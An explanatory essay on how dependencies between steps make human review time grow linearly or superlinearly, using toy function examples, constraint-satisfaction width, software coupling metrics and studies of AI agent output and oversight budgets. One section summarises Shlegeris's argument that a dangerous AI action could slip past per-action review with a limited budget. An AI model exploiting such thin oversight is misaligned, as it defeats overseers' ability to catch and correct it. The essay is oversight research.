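# How dependencies between steps determine the growth of review time

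## What review cost is, and what it means for steps to depend on each other

Review is checking a piece of work to decide whether others can rely on it. Programmers review one another's code before it joins a shared program, referees review mathematical proofs, and people who use AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a long series of actions, with little supervision) review the results. A reviewer has to judge each part of the work and also whether the parts fit together. The time needed to check the fit can grow faster than the number of parts, so work that is twice as long can take more than twice as long to review.

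### Twelve steps, arranged three ways

A *step* is the smallest unit of work that a reviewer judges right or wrong, such as a line of a proof, an agent's action, or a function in a program (a named piece of code that does one job). If an AI agent writes twelve functions, the reviewer has twelve steps to judge.

The steps might be twelve unrelated unit conversions, such as miles to kilometres and pounds to kilograms. A reviewer can check these in any order, and can forget the first six and still judge the other six just as well.

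The functions might instead form a chain. The first reads a file of electricity meter readings, the second blanks out impossible values, the third fills the blanks with estimates, and each later function works on the previous function's output. If the second function writes a zero where it should leave a blank, the third won't replace it with an estimate. Someone reading only the third function would see nothing wrong with it.

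In the worst arrangement, a web, all twelve functions read and change one shared table. The twelfth gives the right answer only if the table is in a certain state when it runs, and any of the other eleven may have changed that state.

A step has a *dependency* on another if a reviewer cannot judge it without knowing something about the other. The *dependency graph* shows the steps as points, with an arrow from each step to those that rely on it. The twelve unit conversions have no arrows between them, and the chain has eleven. If every function in the web relies on every earlier one, eleven arrows leave the first function, ten leave the second, and so on, for a total of 66. With n steps, the total is n(n − 1)/2.

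The graph shows only direct reliance. In the chain, function 12 relies directly on function 11 and indirectly on the ten before that. Review takes much longer if a reviewer who reaches function 12 must go back through all eleven than if they can take function 11 as settled, and the number of arrows does not determine which is necessary.

Designers of large systems try to avoid the full web by grouping steps into *modules*, groups with many dependencies inside and few to the outside. Suppose the agent splits its twelve functions into three groups of four. Each group has its own table and passes only the finished table to the next group. This leaves six arrows inside each group and two between groups, 20 in all. The *interface* of a module is the stated facts about it that the rest of the work may rely on, such as "one row per household, no blanks, readings in kilowatt-hours". A reviewer of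 the second group needs that line and can ignore the four functions behind it if the line is true, but somebody still has to check that it is. *Coupling* means the number and strength of the dependencies between the parts of a piece of work.

### Cost and exponent

*Review cost* is the human time needed to check a piece of work to a fixed standard of thoroughness. For example, a function might take five minutes to check by itself, plus one minute for each direct dependency. Doubling the number of functions would then double the review cost if the average number of direct dependencies per function stayed the same, and more than double it if that average rose.

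| Arrangement | Dependencies, 12 steps | Cost, 12 steps | Dependencies, 24 steps | Cost, 24 steps | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 0 | 60 min | 0 | 120 min | 1.00 |
| Chain | 11 | 71 min | 23 | 143 min | 1.01 |
| Web | 66 | 126 min | 276 | 396 min | 1.65 |

The last column gives the *scaling exponent*, which is b when review cost grows as n to the power b and n is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 2 to the power b, so the cost doubles if b is 1 (linear growth) and more than doubles if b is above 1 (superlinear growth). Under these assumptions, the chain has a higher review cost than the separate items at both sizes, but its cost grows at almost the same rate, so dependencies can raise review cost without making it grow much faster. In the web, they raise the cost and also make it grow much faster. The web is an extreme case,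 though, because each step relies on every earlier step, and the minutes are made up.

### Why thoroughness has to stay fixed

Suppose a reviewer of the web reads each function for five minutes and never looks at a dependency. Twelve functions take an hour and 24 take two hours, so the measured time grows with an exponent of exactly 1. But a full review of the smaller web requires 78 checks (12 functions and 66 dependencies), and this reviewer makes only 12 of them, or 15%. The larger web requires 300, and the reviewer makes 24, or 8%. Another reviewer who spends one hour on every job, whatever its size, would produce an exponent of zero. Neither exponent describes how review time grows with the size of the work when the quality of the review stays the same.

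So an exponent is meaningful only if *review effectiveness*, the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds, stays the same across sizes. The amount of work reviewed doesn't show whether it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when agents are reported to produce large volumes of code behind a human approver, the volume doesn't show how deep the review went, how many defects escaped, or whether the approver ever changed a verdict.

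*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the same problem theoretically, modeling a person who checks a language model's claim over several rounds with a fixed budget of effort. If the person divides the budget equally among the rounds, each extra round leaves less effort for every check. A true claim then has more chances to fail a check, and each check is less reliable. In one worked case, raising the budget from 20 units to 180 raised the longest review that could still be certified from four rounds to ten. Nine times the effort therefore allowed a review only two and a half times as long, though these figures come from chosen parameters, not from timing reviewers.

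How review time grows also depends on which standard stays fixed. Suppose a reviewer judges each function correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of judging all twelve unit conversions correctly is about 89%, and for 24 of them it is about 79%. To keep the same confidence in the whole job as it grew, the reviewer would have to check each function more carefully, even if no function depended on another. Holding the share of errors found constant separates this effect of length from the effect of dependencies.

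### Attention and calendar time

Review cost is the number of hours of attention a review takes. Many records instead give the calendar time from submission to approval, which can be much longer. If a reviewer receives the chain on Thursday, starts on Monday and approves it 71 minutes later, the calendar time is four days, most of it spent waiting.

*Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models the reviewer as a bottleneck with AI outputs waiting in line, so every extra minute spent on one output delays all those behind it. As the line grows, each minute of checking delays more outputs, and reviewers in the model become more selective about what they check. A backlog therefore causes delay and, less visibly, reduces the amount of review, which was supposed to stay fixed.

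Adding people to a task can shorten the calendar time without reducing the total human attention it takes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task of E decisions shared among n people, counting the work of specifying and correcting as well as checking. Splitting the task reduces each person's share, but coordination takes longer with every person added. The best team size and the time to finish both grow as the square root of E. In the version without AI, a task of 5,000 decisions is finished fastest by 100 people, in 100 units of time. By the same formula, a task four times as large would be finished fastest by 200 people, in 200 units, while total human effort would rise about fourfold. Calendar time in this model grows with an exponent of one half and attention with an exponent of 1, so using calendar time to measure review cost would understate how much more attention large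 tasks need.

### Why the question matters for AI

AI agents are taking on longer tasks, and each longer task leaves more steps for someone to check. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can handle by its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which also reports METR's warning that measurements at that length are noisy. Writing at METR about an earlier model, Cotra (2026) gives two reasons for the noise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test set has few very long tasks, and the human times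 for those are more often guesses than measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, makes a sharper objection. It claims that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy real work.

The amount of work agents do is growing even where their success is inconsistent. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's own figures, which show that its agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each day, the agents work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

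The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) had argued two years earlier for thinking about AI oversight in general this way. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* starts from the usual picture of scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable. In that picture, the AI does things whose subtle properties humans cannot understand. Shlegeris accepts that this is part of the problem but thinks a different situation is more central, in which the AI takes a great many actions and people could eventually understand any one of them, but understanding them all would take too long. Oversight techniques should then aim to get better oversight from each hour of human time.

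He concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" disappears for actions so subtle that catching them would use up a whole project's budget. In practice, he argues, a developer has to oversee many actions, so the budget for each must be far below the project's, and that smaller budget determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. He expects much of the risk to come from early systems not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's entire budget, but quite plausible that it would escape the review it actually gets. He also separates oversight that handles too few items at a given quality (throughput) from oversight that arrives too late (latency), which matches the earlier distinction between attention and calendar time. He asks for research on how the quality of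 human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and estimating an exponent at fixed thoroughness would be part of that research.

The main objection in the comments is to the word "action". One commenter imagines a maze-solving AI that turns left at a junction, and asks what it could mean to understand that turn separately from the plan for the whole maze. The answer in the thread uses a more ordinary case, in which an AI has to fix a bug, writes code, runs tests and submits the change for approval. To judge the change, the reviewer needs to understand some of the existing code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, and can consult the full record of what the AI did if necessary. The reviewer has to judge how good this fix is, without needing to know the best possible one. Similarly, the thread's answer for the maze is that one can probably judge the route by where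 it ends and the resources it uses, without judging each turn separately.

That seems right about bug fixes, but it also partly supports the objection, because the "some parts of the existing code" are dependencies. The reply works because there are few of them, and nothing in the thread shows that there will still be few as the work grows. This also matters for Shlegeris's budget. In the invented figures above, reviewing the web takes 10.5 minutes per function with twelve functions and 16.5 with 24. A per-action budget based on small jobs would run out on large ones, even though every action remained understandable.

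### The claim, and whether anyone has measured it

The claim to test is that loosely coupled work takes linear time to review and tightly coupled work takes superlinear time. Practitioners already hold informal versions of this claim. The blog post *Agentic Code Review* says that the review a change needs "depends almost entirely on its blast radius", which is roughly how much else could break if the change is wrong. That is close, but it concerns a single change and mixes the stakes with the time needed for review. For example, a one-line edit to a payment system can put a lot at risk and still take only a minute to judge.

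A direct test would plant known errors in AI-written work of several lengths, with similar coupling between steps, and measure how much reviewing time it takes to find the same share of errors at each length. A brief search found no such measurement for AI work, but it was too limited to show that none exists. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

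Liang comes closest to giving a number, fitting exponents for human effort between 0.999 and 1.004 across simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and four kinds of agent. More capable agents lowered the effort per decision but did not change the exponent. No human reviewed anything in these simulations. They assume that decisions are approximately independent, that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort to check, and that each error takes a fixed amount to correct. Liang acknowledges that the linearity is built in and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". Liang also considers dependent decisions, but only where one high-level instruction saves effort by settling many later decisions, not where checking one decision means going back to others. The twelve unit conversions would therefore give an exponent of 1, but the simulations do not test the chain or the web.

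## When review time grows linearly and when it grows faster

The review costs for twelve and 24 functions all came from one rule: five minutes for each function and one minute for each dependency. In general form,

review time = a × (number of steps) + c × (number of dependencies to check),

where a is the time it takes to judge one step by itself and c is the time it takes to check one dependency. Only the second term can grow faster than the number of steps.

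### Fixed and growing numbers of dependencies

If the average number of dependencies per step, k, stays the same however long the work is, total review time is (a + ck) × n, which grows linearly with the number of steps, n, for any k. With the earlier figures, functions that each rely on eight others take 13 minutes each to review, however many there are.

If the number of dependencies per step grows as n to the power β, the total grows as n to the power 1 + β. As the work gets longer, this term outweighs the other, and the scaling exponent tends to 1 + β. In the web, β is 1, so the exponent tends to 2. If β were one half, work four times as long would have twice as many dependencies per step and eight times as many in total, and the exponent would tend to 1.5.

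Review time can approach quadratic growth only when tasks become long. Suppose each step takes ten minutes to judge by itself, plus one minute for each step it depends on, and depends on a tenth of the steps in the task. Each step then has one dependency in a ten-step task and a hundred in a thousand-step task, and reviewing a task of n steps takes T = 10n + 0.1n² minutes. This formula is illustrative and isn't based on measurements.

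| Steps | Minutes on steps | Minutes on dependencies | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 1.91 |

The local exponent describes how fast review time grows at a given number of steps. It equals 1 plus β times the share of the time spent on dependencies. With ten steps that share is one eleventh, so the exponent is 1.09, and a team timing reviews of this size would probably conclude that review time is linear. If the team then used 1.09 to predict the time for a thousand steps, it would get about 280 hours, while the formula gives more than 1,800. Timings from short tasks can't rule out superlinear growth in long ones, because dependencies may take up too little of the time in short tasks to notice.

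### A long chain is still linear

By the same rule, a chain of 1,000 functions takes 5,999 minutes to review, even though the last function relies directly or indirectly on all 999 others. That is about 84 times the review time of the twelve-function chain for 83 times as many functions.

The review takes this little time because the reviewer reads the chain once, in order. They check the first function, note what it produces, use that to check the second, and so on. When they reach function 600, they already know that the output of function 599 is right, and they don't need to remember why. So the depth of a chain of reasoning doesn't by itself make review time grow faster than linearly.

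### Liang's linear model

The fullest statement of the linear case is Liang's model, the source of the simulated exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. It covers all the human effort in a task that an AI agent carries out. Liang divides this effort into specifying what the agent should do, verifying its output, correcting its errors, and breaking the task into pieces. Each part is a constant times E, the number of decisions in the task, so

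human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E.

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The other constants are the times per decision for verification, correction and decomposition.

The simulations leave out decomposition and calculate the other three kinds of effort separately for each decision. In the medium-novelty setting, 30% of decisions are novel, and each of these takes one unit of effort to specify. Every decision takes 0.05 units to check. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, so 24.5% of all decisions contain an error. Each error takes two units to correct. The expected effort is therefore 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.84 units per decision, whether there are ten decisions or 5,000. The simulation gave 0.841 at 5,000. The fitted exponents differ from 1 only because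 the program draws novelty and errors at random.

Checking is also a small part of the work these exponents describe. It accounts for 0.05 of the 0.84 units (6%) in the medium setting, and for about 3% to 13% across the four settings. The rest is instructing the agent and correcting its errors.

Still, checking every decision is enough to make the total linear. In another calculation, Liang lets the effort on routine decisions grow only with the logarithm of E, but keeps the 0.05 units of checking per decision. When no decisions are novel, the effort per decision levels off at 0.05 under this formula, although Liang describes it as falling towards zero.

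Liang also cites field studies, including a randomized trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks with AI tools than without them. These studies measure how much effort a given kind of task takes. As Liang describes them, none compares human effort across tasks of different lengths, so they provide little evidence about the exponent.

#### If decisions depend on each other

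When decisions depend on each other, contrary to Liang's assumption (A1), specification may take less effort, but review takes more if the reviewer has to compare the decisions.

Suppose that, in the medium setting, checking each pair of decisions adds 0.001 units of effort, an invented figure equal to a fiftieth of the effort of checking one decision. For ten decisions, total effort rises from 8.4 units to about 8.45, too little to notice. For 5,000 decisions, it rises from 4,200 to about 16,700, and the local exponent is about 1.75. Liang's model also has an n(n − 1)/2 term, but it counts pairs of people who have to coordinate, not pairs of decisions.

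Review time can still grow linearly under some kinds of dependence between steps. In another part of the argument, Liang assumes that small errors add up from step to step, so that the work drifts further from what the person intended. A person then has to review the work at *checkpoints* before later steps build on it. If each step is right 99% of the time and every stretch between checkpoints should have at least an 80% chance of being right throughout, a checkpoint is needed every 22 steps. At 95% per step, one is needed every four. The number of checkpoints is proportional to the length of the task, so total review time stays linear as long as each checkpoint takes the same time. This is plausible if the reviewer only has to read the stretch since the last checkpoint.

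#### If nobody reads every step

Liang also assumes (A3) that verification requires inspection, so the effort it takes grows with the size of the output. Liang accepts that automated tests or formal proofs could reduce verification effort to a constant. Total effort would remain linear in the model, because someone still has to specify the novel decisions. The size of the reduction depends on the tests. If a program for meter readings must produce household totals that match the electricity company's own, a reviewer can check the totals in the same few minutes whether the program has twelve functions or 200. But if every function comes with its own tests, someone has to judge whether those tests check the right thing, and that work grows with the number of functions.

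Sampling can keep review time constant, but review then becomes less effective as the work gets longer. Reading a tenth of the steps takes a tenth of the time, but that time still grows linearly. Reading a fixed number of steps takes constant time, and for some purposes it is enough. A reviewer who picks 59 steps at random and finds them all correct can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the steps are wrong, however long the work is. But those 59 steps contain, on average, more than half the errors in a hundred-step task and only about 6% of those in a thousand-step task. Sampling is even less effective at checking dependencies, since a random tenth of the steps includes both ends of only about 1% of them.

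### Four routes to superlinear growth

Review time for the long chain grows linearly because each function relies directly on only one other, the reviewer remembers what that one delivers, nothing changes after the reviewer has checked it, and it is clear which functions rely on which. If any of these conditions fails, review time can grow faster than the work.

**More dependencies per step.** In the web, the tenth function has nine others to fit in with, and the hundredth has 99.

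A reviewer who has forgotten what an earlier step established has to read it again or work it out again. If the reviewer goes back over only the last three functions each time, the total is higher but still grows linearly. If the reviewer goes back over every earlier function, at a minute each, the chain of twelve takes 126 minutes, the same as the web, although the chain has only eleven dependencies.

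When somebody corrects a step, the reviewer may have to recheck the steps that rely on it. Longer work usually contains more errors and so needs more corrections. Review time still grows linearly if each correction means rechecking about the same number of steps, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if each correction means rechecking a fixed share of the whole work.

**Unstated dependencies.** A reviewer who can't see which steps depend on each other has to find out, and spends most of that effort on unrelated pairs. A chain of 1,000 functions has 999 real dependencies among 499,500 possible pairs. At five seconds a pair, ruling out the rest would take nearly 700 hours, compared with 100 hours for the review itself. Even the unit conversions, which are independent, would take superlinear time to review if the reviewer couldn't see that they were and had to check every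 pair.

### Searching for what the author left unstated

The reviewer has a different problem when they know which steps affect each other but not what each step assumes. Suppose each of the twelve functions has a setting with two options, and certain options for one function work only with certain options for another. The author claims that the program works with some combination of options but doesn't say which. The reviewer has to decide whether such a combination exists.

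Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. Dechter's encyclopedia article *Constraint Satisfaction* defines it as a set of variables (here, the twelve settings), a set of possible values for each, and a set of constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

With a list of the settings, the reviewer needs only one test per constraint, which means eleven tests for the chain and 66 for the web. Without the list, the reviewer faces 4,096 possible combinations of settings for twelve functions and nearly 17 million for 24. Trying them one by one quickly becomes impractical as functions are added, but some arrangements allow a much faster method.

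In the chain, the reviewer can start from the end. They check the four combinations of settings for functions 11 and 12, and write down which settings of function 11 work with at least one setting of function 12. Nothing else about function 12 affects the rest of the chain, so the reviewer can set it aside and do the same with function 11. After eleven rounds and 44 combinations, they know whether a solution exists. If it does, they can go forward through the chain and choose a setting for each function without having to undo any choice.

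The notes get bigger when a function is linked to several others. Dechter and Pearl (1988), who call this procedure adaptive consistency, give an example with five variables. Four of them, A, C, E and D, form a ring, and B is linked only to D. Setting B aside leaves a note about D alone. Setting A aside is harder because A is linked to both C and D, so the note has to record which pairs of values for C and D are still possible. This adds a constraint between C and D that wasn't there before.

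The *width* of the procedure is the largest number of variables that any one note must cover, which is two in this example. The width depends on the order in which the reviewer sets variables aside, and the *treewidth* of the network is the smallest width that any order gives. A chain, or any branching arrangement without rings, has a treewidth of 1. A web, in which every variable is linked to every other, has a treewidth of n − 1.

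For a function whose note covers w others, the reviewer must look at every combination of w + 1 settings. With d options for each setting, the whole search takes about n × d^(w+1) combinations. Freuder (1990), in *Complexity of K-Tree Structured Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved a bound of this form and stressed that it is linear in n as long as the width w and the number of options d stay fixed. One of his examples is placing queens on a chessboard, one in each row, so that none attacks another. In the ordinary puzzle every row constrains every other, but if each queen has to avoid only those in the previous m rows, the width is m, however many rows there are.

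Width greatly affects the size of the search, even when each function has few links. The figures below are for 100 functions with two options each.

| Arrangement | Most links at one function | Width | Tests with settings listed | Combinations without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 1 | 99 | 400 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 100 | 800 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 4 | 10 | 180 | 204,800 |

Each function in the grid links only to its immediate neighbours, yet the search is 256 times as large as for the ring. If the grid is lengthened into a strip that is still ten functions wide, the width stays at 10 and the search grows linearly, though each added function adds 2,048 combinations. If the grid instead grows to 20 × 20, the width rises to 20 and the search to about 840 million combinations. With the settings listed, the larger grid needs 760 tests, about four times as many as the original grid, and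 it has four times as many functions.

A fixed number of dependencies per step therefore keeps the time to check stated values linear, but not the time to search for values. Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, notes that the search can remain NP-hard even when each variable is linked to at most three others. No known method solves NP-hard problems in time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size.

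Two options per setting, with constraints only between pairs, is a special case. Marx points out that other methods solve it quickly in any arrangement, so the 204,800 combinations are a requirement of this procedure, not of the problem itself. With three options, those methods no longer apply, and the procedure needs 27 combinations per function in the ring and 177,147 in the grid. For webs, Marx shows that no method can keep the exponent of d growing more slowly than the number of variables. The proof relies on the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time.

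Review time also depends on the order of work. Suppose eleven functions are each linked only to one configuration file. A reviewer who finishes the functions before the file looks at four combinations for each function. A reviewer who starts with the file needs a note covering all eleven functions at once, which means looking at 4,096 combinations. *Bucket Elimination* (2013) gives a less extreme example, a network with a width of 2 in one order and 3 in the reverse order. The better order is easy to see here, but Dechter and Pearl point out that finding the best order for a large network is a hard problem.

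Freuder also suggests removing constraints until the network is narrow enough to solve. A reviewer could save time in the same way by checking fewer dependencies. But reducing the web of twelve functions to a width of 2 would mean ignoring 45 of its 66 dependencies, so the measured time would be for a less thorough review.

These counts are upper limits on a systematic search, not predictions of how many minutes a person would take, and according to Dechter's article, worst-case analysis is often too pessimistic. A human reviewer would usually look for a clue in the code that settles one of the values, or ask the author, and would rarely search systematically. The work usually fixes most of the values, so the reviewer only has to find them and test whether they fit. The reviewer has to search when the author has left the values open, as in a proof where each lemma holds "for a suitable constant"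 and no single choice of constants has been shown to work for all the lemmas together. Asking the author to write the values down replaces the search with one test per constraint, which saves the most time in the wide arrangements.

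## How coupling is measured

Review time can grow superlinearly when the number of dependencies per step grows with the work. Finding out whether this happens in a real program requires counting its dependencies. Software engineers have done this for decades, mostly to predict which parts of a program will contain bugs or be hard to change. The counting is easy because a tool can read the source code and list which parts use which. But different measures can rank the same work differently, and one of the best known gives the chain and the web the same score.

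### Counting direct links

*Link density* is the number of direct links divided by the number of possible ones. Sturtevant's *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013) counts each part as linked to itself, so n parts have n² possible links. By that count, the chain of twelve functions has 23 links out of 144 (16%) and the web has 78 (54%). Large programs have far lower densities, so *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* gives the browser's density as links per 10,000 pairs of files.

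Density doesn't show where the links are. A system in which eleven functions rely on one configuration file has the same density as the chain, 23 links out of 144, but an error in that file can directly affect all eleven functions.

*Fan-in* and *fan-out* do show this. In Sturtevant's usage, a file's fan-in is the number of other files that rely on it directly, and its fan-out is the number that it relies on. The configuration file has a fan-in of 11 and a fan-out of 0. Henry and Kafura (1981), in *Software Structure Metrics Based on Information Flow*, followed the flow of information instead, so their fan-in is what flows into a function and their fan-out is what flows out. They combined the two in one score:

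complexity = length × (fan-in × fan-out)².

If each arrow in the dependency graph is one flow, a 20-line function in the middle of the chain scores 20 × (1 × 1)² = 20. The sixth function in the web takes in five flows and sends out six, so at the same length it scores 20 × (5 × 6)² = 18,000. The twelfth function scores zero because nothing relies on it, yet a reviewer has to check it against eleven others. The score also grows much faster than review time. Doubling the web from twelve functions to 24 of the same length multiplies the total score by 40, but review time only roughly triples under the earlier rule of five minutes per function and one per dependency.

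Chidamber and Kemerer's *coupling between objects* (CBO), introduced in 1994, measures coupling in programs made of classes. A class is a bundle of data with the functions that work on it, and its CBO is the number of other classes that it uses or that use it. Each of those classes adds one to the count, whether the connection is a single call or reliance on a dozen details of the other's behaviour. CBO therefore doesn't measure how much a reviewer needs to know about each connected class.

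### Files that change together

Two files can depend on each other even if neither uses the other's code. Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018) argue that links in the code miss "logical and hidden dependencies", and that the project's history reveals many of them, because developers tend to change such files together. A simple measure is the share of one file's changes that also included the other. If developers changed file A 20 times and file B 10 times, and 8 of those changes included both, the link is 40% of A's changes and 80% of B's.

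This measure depends on how people submit changes. Sturtevant, who used change records for another purpose, discarded every day on which one person had submitted more than 135 changes. Most of these were automated edits, such as new copyright notices in every file, which would make unrelated files look coupled. An AI agent that submits twelve unit conversions together has the same effect, creating 66 false links. The measure also can't be used on a program that nobody has changed yet, because it has no change history.

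### Links inside and between groups

Network researchers use a score called *modularity*, or Q, to judge how well a division into groups fits a graph. Q is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links connected parts at random but each part kept its number of links. The expected share is found by squaring each group's share of all link ends and adding the results.

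When the agent split its twelve functions into three groups of four, 18 of the 20 links (90%) were inside groups. The share expected by chance is about 33%, so Q, the difference between the two, is 0.57. Dividing the web into the same groups gives a Q of −0.06, because slightly fewer links fall inside groups than expected by chance.

The chain scores 0.48 with the same division, although it has no modules and could be cut anywhere. A chain of 1,000 functions, cut into 40 groups of 25, scores 0.94, nearly twice as high, but each function still relies on just one other. Q also ignores the direction of links, so it can't show whether a reviewer could check one group before the next.

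### The design structure matrix and propagation cost

The *design structure matrix*, which Steward described in 1981, is a grid with one row and one column for each part. In Sturtevant's version, a mark means that the part in that row relies on the part in that column. If some ordering of the parts puts every mark on or below the diagonal, each part relies only on earlier ones, so a reviewer can go through them in that order. If no such ordering exists, some parts rely on each other in a loop.

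*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) uses such matrices to compare programs by their *propagation cost*, the share of ordered pairs of parts in which a change to one part could reach the other. To calculate it, one adds a mark for every indirect dependency, counts all the marks, including one for each part with itself, and divides by n².

In a chain of six steps, the first step relies only on itself, the second on itself and the first, and so on up to the sixth, which relies on all six. That makes 21 marks in 36 cells, a propagation cost of 58%. Removing the link between the third and fourth steps splits the chain into two chains of three, with six marks each. The propagation cost falls to 12 out of 36, or 33%, while the number of direct links falls only from five to four.

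One or two links can make an even larger difference if they close a loop. Sturtevant gives an example of twelve parts arranged in modules, with a density of 33% and a propagation cost of 56%. Adding two careless links raises the density to 34% and the propagation cost to 100%, because one of them closes a loop that runs through the whole system. Every part then relies, at least indirectly, on every other, so a reviewer can't start with a part that relies only on itself. Without loops, the propagation cost of n parts can't exceed (n + 1)/2n, which is 54% for twelve parts, so a higher figure means there is a loop.

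Below that limit, propagation cost is much less informative about review time. The table shows the measures for twelve functions, using groups of four to calculate Q and the earlier rule to calculate review times. In the grouped arrangement, the last function of each group passes the finished table to the first function of the next.

| Arrangement | Direct links | Link density | Propagation cost | Q | Review time |
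|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 0 | 8% | 8% | undefined | 60 min |
| Chain | 11 | 16% | 54% | 0.48 | 71 min |
| Three groups of four | 20 | 22% | 54% | 0.57 | 80 min |
| Web | 66 | 54% | 54% | −0.06 | 126 min |

The chain, the groups and the web all have the same propagation cost, because in each of them every function relies directly or indirectly on every earlier one. A reviewer of the chain can take function 11 as settled when checking function 12, but the measure still counts the ten functions before function 11. It also gives a link through a well-stated interface the same weight as any other. This suits the measure's purpose, which is to estimate how far a change might spread, but a reviewer who reads the work once, in order, needs a different estimate.

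Benkoczi and colleagues use a variant based on the matrix exponential, which gives longer paths less weight. If all links are equally strong, a path of two links has half the weight of a direct link, and a path of three has a sixth. This would distinguish the chain from the web, but the weights come from the formula rather than from measurements of how long people take.

MacCormack and colleagues found that the Linux operating system had a more modular design than the first version of the Mozilla web browser. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than Linux. So a program's size doesn't determine its coupling. *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) gives a smaller example, in which three students wrote the same questionnaire program for a software design course, with propagation costs of 25%, 37% and 51%. In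 the most tightly coupled version, one class relied on every type of question and answer. In the other two, the corresponding class relied only on a general "question" class, so it didn't have to change when the students changed or added a type of question.

Mo and colleagues also object that propagation cost tends to fall as programs get larger. In their sample of 108 open-source projects, propagation cost was below 20% in 70% of the projects with more than 1,000 files but in only about 48% of the smaller ones. They propose *decoupling level* instead, which is higher when more of a program consists of small modules that developers can replace independently. A program of 100 files scores 100% if the files form 25 unconnected modules of four, 50% if they form four unconnected modules of 25, and 35% if they form a single module. The penalty for size begins above five files, a threshold based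 partly on research into how much people can keep in mind at once. But decoupling level also includes indirect dependents, so a module adds nothing to the score if everything in the layers below relies on it, even if mostly indirectly.

### How the measures change as the work grows

A single density or propagation cost does not show how review time scales. Density falls from 16% in the chain of twelve functions to 8% in a chain of 24, yet the review time per function is almost the same. The web's density falls only from 54% to 52%, but its review time more than triples.

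Measurements at several sizes give an estimate of β, the rate at which dependencies per step grow, and therefore of the scaling exponent, which tends to 1 + β. The average number of links per step, including the link to itself, is the density times n. If density stays constant as the work grows, β is therefore close to 1. If density halves whenever the work doubles, β is 0. If it halves whenever the work quadruples, β is one half.

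The same arithmetic applies to propagation cost, which includes indirect dependencies. A program of 500 files with a propagation cost of 20% has an average of 100 files within reach of each file, while a program of 2,000 files at 10% has 200. The fall in propagation cost that Mo and colleagues treat as a defect of the measure can therefore occur even as each change might affect more files.

Sturtevant's thesis contains a rare series of measurements from one growing program, covering eight releases of a commercial product whose maker he calls Iron Bridge. He sorted its files by how many others they could reach, and how many could reach them, through direct and indirect links. *Core* files were high on both counts and *peripheral* files low on both. *Utility* files had many others relying on them but relied on few themselves, and *control* files were the reverse.

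Over the eight releases, the number of files grew by about 40%, from 9,937 to 13,941. The core doubled, from 3,441 files to 6,861, so its share rose from 35% to 49%. If the core's size and the total number of files were related by a power law, the core would have grown roughly as the square of the total.

The exact figure deserves some caution because Sturtevant set the boundary between "high" and "low" at a visible jump in the scores. In the sixth release, about 1,200 files disappeared from the control category and the periphery gained about 1,100. Both changes reversed in the seventh, which looks more like a shift in the boundary than a redesign. But the core grew in every release. Its doubling would be a reason to expect superlinear review time in this program if a reviewer had to follow the indirect links, but if direct links were enough, the size of the core wouldn't show whether to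 expect it.

### What the measures predict

None of this shows that coupling slows anyone's work. Sturtevant tested whether coupling is associated with bugs and lower productivity. For bugs, he used 94,364 observations, each of one file in one release, and adjusted for the file's length and age, changes unrelated to bugs, and the amount of branching inside its functions. A typical file with simple internals received 0.059 bug-fixing changes per release if it was peripheral and 0.200, or 3.4 times as many, if it was core. Utility files received about 1.5 times as many as peripheral files, and control files 2.4 times as many.

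When Sturtevant added direct fan-in and fan-out to the analysis, fan-out was statistically significant and fan-in generally wasn't. That matches the higher figure for control files, and it makes sense if errors come from misunderstanding the parts a file relies on. A reviewer also has to know about those parts to judge the file.

The productivity results are closer to a measure of human time. Sturtevant used 478 observations, each of one developer in one release, covering 178 developers. He compared each person's output when they worked more in the core with their output when they worked less there. The model predicts that a typical developer who only fixed bugs would change 2,815 lines per release in peripheral files and 1,567 in core files, a drop of 44%. For new features, the drop is 43%. The thesis's abstract gives a figure of 50%, but the model of total output, including both bug fixes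 and new features, implies a drop of only about a third. The results also measure lines written rather than lines reviewed, a shorter fix isn't necessarily a worse one, and all the developers worked for one firm.

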